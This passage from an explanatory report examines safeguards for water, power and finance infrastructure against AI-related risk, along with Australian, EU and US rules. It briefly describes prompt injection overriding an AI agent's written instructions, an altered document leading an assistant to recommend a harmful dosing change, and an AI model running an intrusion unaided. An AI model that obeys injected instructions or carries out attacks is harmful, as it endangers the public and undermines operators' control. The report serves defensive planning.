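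In finance, the main difficulty is keeping procedures stable. For decades, trades have happened faster than people can react, and price limits offer some protection from faulty programs. But banks now face more patches, more frequent changes and suppliers they can't fully inspect. Knight Capital's failure came from an incomplete update to eight servers, and faster patching gives every bank more chances to make a similar mistake.

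Other sectors can't copy market halts directly. An exchange can pause trading and cancel bad trades afterwards, but a grid has to keep running and a utility can't undo a burst main. They could copy DORA's register, so that a grid operator could see which small generators share a remote-access supplier. They could also limit the total effect of many small actions. If the water utility normally changes one trip point a month, its work-order system could hold any change after the second in a month until an engineer had recalculated the limits. The system would then have held the changes from the altered bulletin described earlier at the third pump, even though each order looked correct on its own.

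## Which safeguards still work, and what do the rules require?

A motor's local-control switch works equally well however fast or well informed the attacker is, but a secret network address gives less protection against a faster or better-informed one. Most safeguards fall between these two because they combine a physical barrier with something people have to notice, remember or keep up to date. The table sorts the main safeguards by what they depend on. The ratings in the third column are judgements, not measurements.

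| Safeguard | What it needs | How much AI weakens it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data export | Hardware with no return path, and no other route into the plant | Hardly at all | No remote control or repair over that link |
| Physical limits and hard-wired interlocks | Correct engineering, and nobody changing the limits on bad advice | Hardly at all | Extra shutdowns, and site visits to change anything |
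| Least-privilege tool access | Permissions that stay accurate as software changes | Somewhat | A less useful assistant and regular reviews |
| Rehearsed manual operation | Enough skilled people, and a process that can wait for them | Somewhat, if skills fade | Training and staff |
| Approval gates | A reviewer with time and independent information | A lot, if harm comes quickly or the reviewer trusts the AI | Staff time and slower work |

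### Barriers that don't depend on the attacker's skill

A one-way gateway, or data diode, typically has a light transmitter on the plant side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the office side, so no signal, including a command, can travel back. Ordinary network connections need replies to confirm that data has arrived, so software on the plant side imitates the replies and a program on the office side rebuilds the data. If a reading is lost, the office side can't request it again.

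CISA and its partners recommend a wider range of designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing access to the plant. Some of these are weaker than a diode, because a firewall that lets data out usually lets replies back in. A diode blocks those replies, but it also stops the vendor from fixing faults remotely. Someone has to carry updates into the plant on USB drives or laptops, so the utility needs a safe way to check those devices.

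A hard-wired interlock physically prevents a machine from running unless some other condition is met. At a treatment works, engineers can wire a flow switch into the chlorine pump's power supply, so that the pump stops when too little water is passing. At its maximum of 400 grams an hour, the dosing pump described earlier could raise the chlorine concentration to 16 milligrams per litre if an attacker cut the flow. If the switch cuts the power below 80 cubic metres an hour, the highest concentration the pump can produce is 5 milligrams per litre. A higher threshold would reduce that further, but it would also stop the pump more often when demand dips at night, which is dangerous because the water would not be disinfected.

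Engineers can only build interlocks for events they have thought of. Idaho National Laboratory's redesign method, consequence-driven engineering, begins by finding those events. It has four stages:

1. The utility lists the few events it could not tolerate, such as poisoning a whole town.
2. Engineers map everything involved in each event, including the pump, the flow meter, the chlorine analyser and the supplier's laptop.
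3. They work out what an attacker would have to reach and know to cause it.
4. They change the design so that the event becomes impossible or much less harmful, and add monitoring where they can't.

Frontier AI mostly affects the third stage, where engineers can no longer assume that an attack is unlikely just because it takes rare knowledge. If the fourth stage removes the event, the likelihood of an attack no longer matters. Steffenson says the aim is to limit the consequences without disconnecting systems wholesale. He calls redesign a one-time investment, which is optimistic because the utility has to repeat the analysis whenever the plant changes. Redesign is cheapest when equipment needs replacing anyway, since a smaller dosing pump may cost no more than a large one.

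### Safeguards that depend on people

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. Software outside the model has to enforce this for an AI agent, because a prompt injection can override a written instruction such as "never change a set point." The permissions also need regular review, because updates can add functions.

Approval gates work best when the reviewer has evidence that didn't come from the AI. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, for example by listening to a pump or measuring a voltage. If the operator sees only the AI's recommendation and reasoning, the gate adds delay but little protection.

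Manual operation works without a network, but only if staff remember how to do it. If two staff run a utility's treatment works by hand for four hours every quarter, the practice takes 32 staff hours a year. They may also find missing parts, such as a valve handle removed years ago, in time to replace them.

### Zero trust in plants built on trust

In zero trust, a system decides each request by who is asking, under what conditions and at what risk, and gives no credit for coming from inside the network. Its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, explains how to use this approach in a plant. The agencies say that applying the office version wholesale is "neither reasonable nor feasible" there, and many of their recommendations are compromises:

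- Plants should keep their login system entirely separate from the office's, so that a stolen office account doesn't work on the controls.
- Contractors should connect through one closely monitored computer, with a second login check, and only during agreed maintenance windows.
- Operators need emergency accounts that bypass the usual checks, because a login screen that locks them out during a chemical leak is itself a hazard.
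- Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, usually matter more than encryption. If a certificate expires, a signed but unencrypted message can still get through.
- Staff should mostly find devices by listening to network traffic, because an active scan can knock an old controller offline.

The agencies also want operators to decide in advance when to disconnect or shut down. An intruder on the safety network may justify stopping the plant, while one on a disconnected engineering computer may not.

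Old equipment is the main obstacle to zero trust because, as Capra and colleagues note, many devices can't run authentication software. The Pentagon's November 2025 guidance on zero trust for OT lists 105 activities, but the Pentagon doesn't expect most of its sites to complete them all. Security staff can put a modern gateway in front of an old controller, but the controller will still accept commands from anyone who gets past the gateway.

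Most of CISA's guide applies well to AI agents, although it doesn't cover AI separately. An agent can have its own identity, narrow permissions and access that expires. Zero trust would have limited which other systems the attacker could reach through the assistant, but it would not have stopped the altered pump bulletin, because the assistant was a legitimate user making a request it was allowed to make.

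### The nine agencies' four principles

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partners deals with AI directly. Its first principle is to understand AI, including how it fails and how relying on it can erode staff's skills. The second is to consider whether the plant needs AI at all, and to prefer an established method if one would do the job. The agencies illustrate this with a fictional generator, where an AI system must predict failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and rarely raise a false alarm.

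The third principle, on governance, requires that someone be responsible for the system, that staff test it on equipment that isn't running the plant, and that the operator set thresholds for going back to a non-AI method. The fourth requires oversight and a safe way to fail, including plans for bypassing or replacing the AI. The agencies acknowledge that technical standards for AI were written mainly for IT, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

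The advice is sensible, and most of it follows from ordinary engineering practice. But it is voluntary, and the agencies don't report how any plant fared after following it. Several companies that sell security products, including Darktrace, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the document, as did the oil company BP.

### A water-treatment assistant from start to finish

Thapa and colleagues call it "bounded deployment" when an AI system's authority, connections and possible consequences are deliberately limited. The water utility could take this approach with an assistant that suggests chlorine doses as the river water changes. The example and its numbers are invented. The plant treats 100 cubic metres an hour and normally adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre.

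| Stage | What the utility does |
|---|---|
| Need | Tries a conventional dosing formula first, and buys the assistant only if it could save 10% of the chlorine without making the water less safe |
| Worst case | Fits the flow interlock, and programs the controller to reject any dose outside 1.5 to 2.5 milligrams per litre |
| Connection | Exports readings through a one-way gateway to an office server with no internet access |
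| Authority | Lets the assistant read those readings and a library of approved documents, and fill in one recommendation form |
| Testing | Runs it for three months without showing operators its suggestions, then tries it with broken sensors and altered documents |
| Approval | Has an operator test a water sample by hand before entering a change; the controller accepts at most 0.2 milligrams per litre every four hours |
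| Monitoring | Logs inputs and outputs under the assistant's own identity, and switches it off if operators reject more than three of any 20 suggestions |
| Changes | Repeats the tests after any change to the model, the documents or the treatment process |
| Failure | Keeps the last approved dose, returns to the formula, and practises doing so every three months |

If an attacker fully controlled the assistant and the operators accepted everything it suggested, raising the dose from 2 to 2.5 would still take three changes over at least eight hours, and the operators would test the water each time. To raise the dose further, the attacker would also have to reach the controller, and even then the interlock would keep the concentration at or below 5.

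A dose that is too low is harder to guard against. After heavy rain, dirty river water uses up more chlorine, so a dose of 1.5 might leave too little to protect homes at the far end of the network. The controller would accept that dose because it is within the permitted range. Operators therefore have to measure both how much chlorine they add and how much remains in the water, including at distant taps.

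These restrictions also affect whether the assistant is worth having. If it makes two suggestions a day and an operator spends 15 minutes checking each, the work takes about 183 hours a year. The plant uses around 1,750 kilograms of chlorine a year, so a 10% saving is 175 kilograms, which is worth far less than the operator's time. At a works 50 times larger, the assistant could save almost nine tonnes for the same checking time. The small utility should probably keep its formula. Dropping the checks could make the assistant look worthwhile, but the utility would then be saving money by accepting a risk it had previously judged too high.

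### How good is the evidence?

The best evidence for these measures would be a trial comparing plants that adopted them with similar plants that didn't, but neither CISA guide cites one. A trial matters less for diodes and interlocks, because engineers can test them directly. They can try to send data backwards through the diode, or cut the flow and see whether the pump stops. They still have to check that nobody has installed a modem that bypasses the diode.

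The evidence for most other safeguards comes from individual cases, which show that the safeguards can work but not how often they do. A password stopped the intruder at Monterrey, a local-control setting blocked a remote start in Booz Allen's laboratory, and manual switching helped keep the 2015 Ukrainian outage under ten hours.

ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that Booz Allen's "counter-AI playbooks" reduced autonomous attackers' success by more than 95%. This is the most impressive result, but the company was testing its own approach. It announced the figure alongside Guile, a product that plants false signals in a network to lead an attacking AI towards decoys, so the result isn't evidence for zero trust or for any of the physical safeguards.

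ExecutiveBiz doesn't give the number of tests or the success rate without the playbooks. If attackers had succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts, a 95% reduction would leave four successes. With a 4% chance per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of getting in within 17 attempts, although each attempt would risk detection. Decoys work only while the attacker can't tell them from real systems. Attackers can buy security products and practise against them, so the 95% figure may fall once Guile is in wide use.

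### What Australian and European law requires

Australia and the European Union have binding rules that can apply to AI in infrastructure, but only one of the three main laws was written for AI.

| | Australia: SOCI Act | EU: NIS2 Directive | EU: AI Act, high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Owners and operators of critical assets in 11 sectors | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Providers of high-risk AI, and organisations that use it |
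| Main duties | Register assets and, for many types of asset, run a risk management programme | Manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and train management | Manage risk, document and log the system, and design it for human oversight |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 12 hours for the most serious cyber incidents | First warning within 24 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
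| When it applies | Now | Now, through national laws | From 2 December 2027 for infrastructure safety components |

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI) as technology-neutral, so operators must manage a risk from AI like any other. Each operator's risk management programme must cover cyber security, suppliers, staff and physical hazards, and its board approves an annual report on the programme. A water system normally counts as critical only if it serves at least 100,000 connections.

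NIS2 lists ten areas that an organisation's security measures must cover, including backups, access control and the handling of software flaws. Managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. The directive generally applies to organisations with about 50 or more staff, although countries can include smaller ones that provide an essential service. Banks follow DORA instead for most of these matters.

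The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The provider normally checks the system's compliance itself. The organisation using the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028.

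It's unclear whether the chlorine assistant would be high-risk. The Act's preamble gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of a safety component, and a wrong chlorine dose could endanger health. But the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, and a vendor could argue that the operator makes the decision here. The preamble also excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so defensive software might fall outside the high-risk rules even though it could stop a plant by disconnecting equipment after a false alarm.

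### Do these laws assume systems that operators can see?

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that infrastructure regulation assumes that systems are identifiable, have clear boundaries and behave in ways the operator can observe. Staff who use AI without approval break all three assumptions. An organisation might then comply on paper but be unable to show how it made a decision. The texts of the three laws support part of this argument.

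The case is weakest on identifiability. SOCI's register lists assets such as water networks, not every program inside them. Its risk programme rules specifically mention remote access to control systems and storing or processing sensitive operational information outside Australia. An employee who uploads a network diagram to a foreign chatbot creates the second risk even if the employer has never heard of the chatbot. NIS2 similarly requires organisations to protect against all hazards. Both laws leave operators to find unknown AI systems themselves and don't excuse them for missing any.

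The AI Act depends much more on clear boundaries, because it classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended. A general-purpose chatbot isn't intended to set chlorine doses, so its vendor doesn't owe the high-risk duties if an operator asks it for a dose. The Act partly addresses this by transferring the provider's duties to any organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. However, a utility where a few employees have started asking a chatbot for advice is unlikely to realise that this has made it a provider.

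Under SOCI and NIS2, the reporting period begins when the organisation becomes aware of an incident, and any reporting rule has to do something similar. If an altered document leads an AI assistant to recommend a bad setting and everyone treats the result as an ordinary mistake, that period never begins. The board could then approve an honest annual report that omits the organisation's most serious AI failure. The AI Act's logging rules would help investigators with an approved high-risk system, but not with a conversation an employee had with an assistant on their own phone.

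### Voluntary advice in the United States

In the United States, federal policy on AI in infrastructure is mostly advice. CISA and its partners say that all actions under their guidance are voluntary. In January 2026, CISA and Britain's NCSC, with the FBI and other partners, released eight principles for secure OT connections but set no deadline for implementing them. NERC's mandatory grid standards don't set separate rules for AI. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to computer systems, every five years, but federal law doesn't specify which safeguards they must install.

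The government has also struggled to measure the risk from AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess it every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first 17 assessments. None of them measured both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024). FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says* adds that seven assessments partly addressed how to reduce the risks and the other ten didn't address this. The agencies had only 90 days to complete the assessments, and the Department of Homeland Security's instructions were incomplete.

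Without both numbers, an agency can't tell whether a frequent minor problem or a rare disaster is the greater risk. The department agreed to fix its instructions and planned to finish by November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and that March he ordered a review of infrastructure policy. As a result, the department paused work on National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), the policy that gives sector agencies their role in setting security requirements. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion estimated for 31 March 2027. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues cite NSM-22 as part of an international shift towards enforceable duties, but the pause makes the United States a poor example of that shift.

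Pressure for binding rules grew during 2026, especially after the summer's attacks on water utilities. In the second half of the year, ExecutiveBiz reported that Booz Allen wanted each sector to have enforceable deadlines for operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks.

### Should some safeguards be mandatory?

The case for legal minimums rests mainly on incentives. Steffenson points out that digital connections are cheap and save money immediately, while resilience is hard to value until it's needed. The owner of a small generator also bears little of the cost if an attacker disconnects fifty such plants together. Voluntary warnings didn't solve this problem in the water sector, where many controllers were still exposed in July 2026 despite an official warning that April.

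Cost is the main objection to mandatory rules. A safeguard that costs $50,000 regardless of a utility's size would cost 50 cents per connection at a utility with 100,000 connections and $50 at one with 1,000. Mandatory rules can also divert effort from more serious problems, as critics say NERC's patching rule does. Old devices may be unable to comply, and a detailed rule about AI could be out of date before a utility finishes buying the equipment it requires. GAO's findings are another reason for caution, because the government could choose the wrong minimum requirements if it hasn't measured the risks.

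Legal authority is also a problem. In 2023, EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the requirement in court, and EPA withdrew it later that year. A lasting cybersecurity rule for water systems would probably need new legislation.

These objections are much weaker against a short list of minimum requirements that don't depend on predicting what AI will do. Rules could require utilities to remove controllers from the public internet, replace default passwords and show once a year that they can run essential equipment by hand. They could also bar language models from changing safety limits and require an engineer to independently recalculate any change a model recommends. Small utilities would need money or shared engineers to comply, and without either, a mandate might produce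 little more than paperwork.

Booz Allen's proposal would be harder to enforce because there is no accepted test for whether a water utility is "ready" for AI-enabled attacks. Regulators would have to rely on assessments from specialists, and Booz Allen is one of the companies that could sell those assessments.
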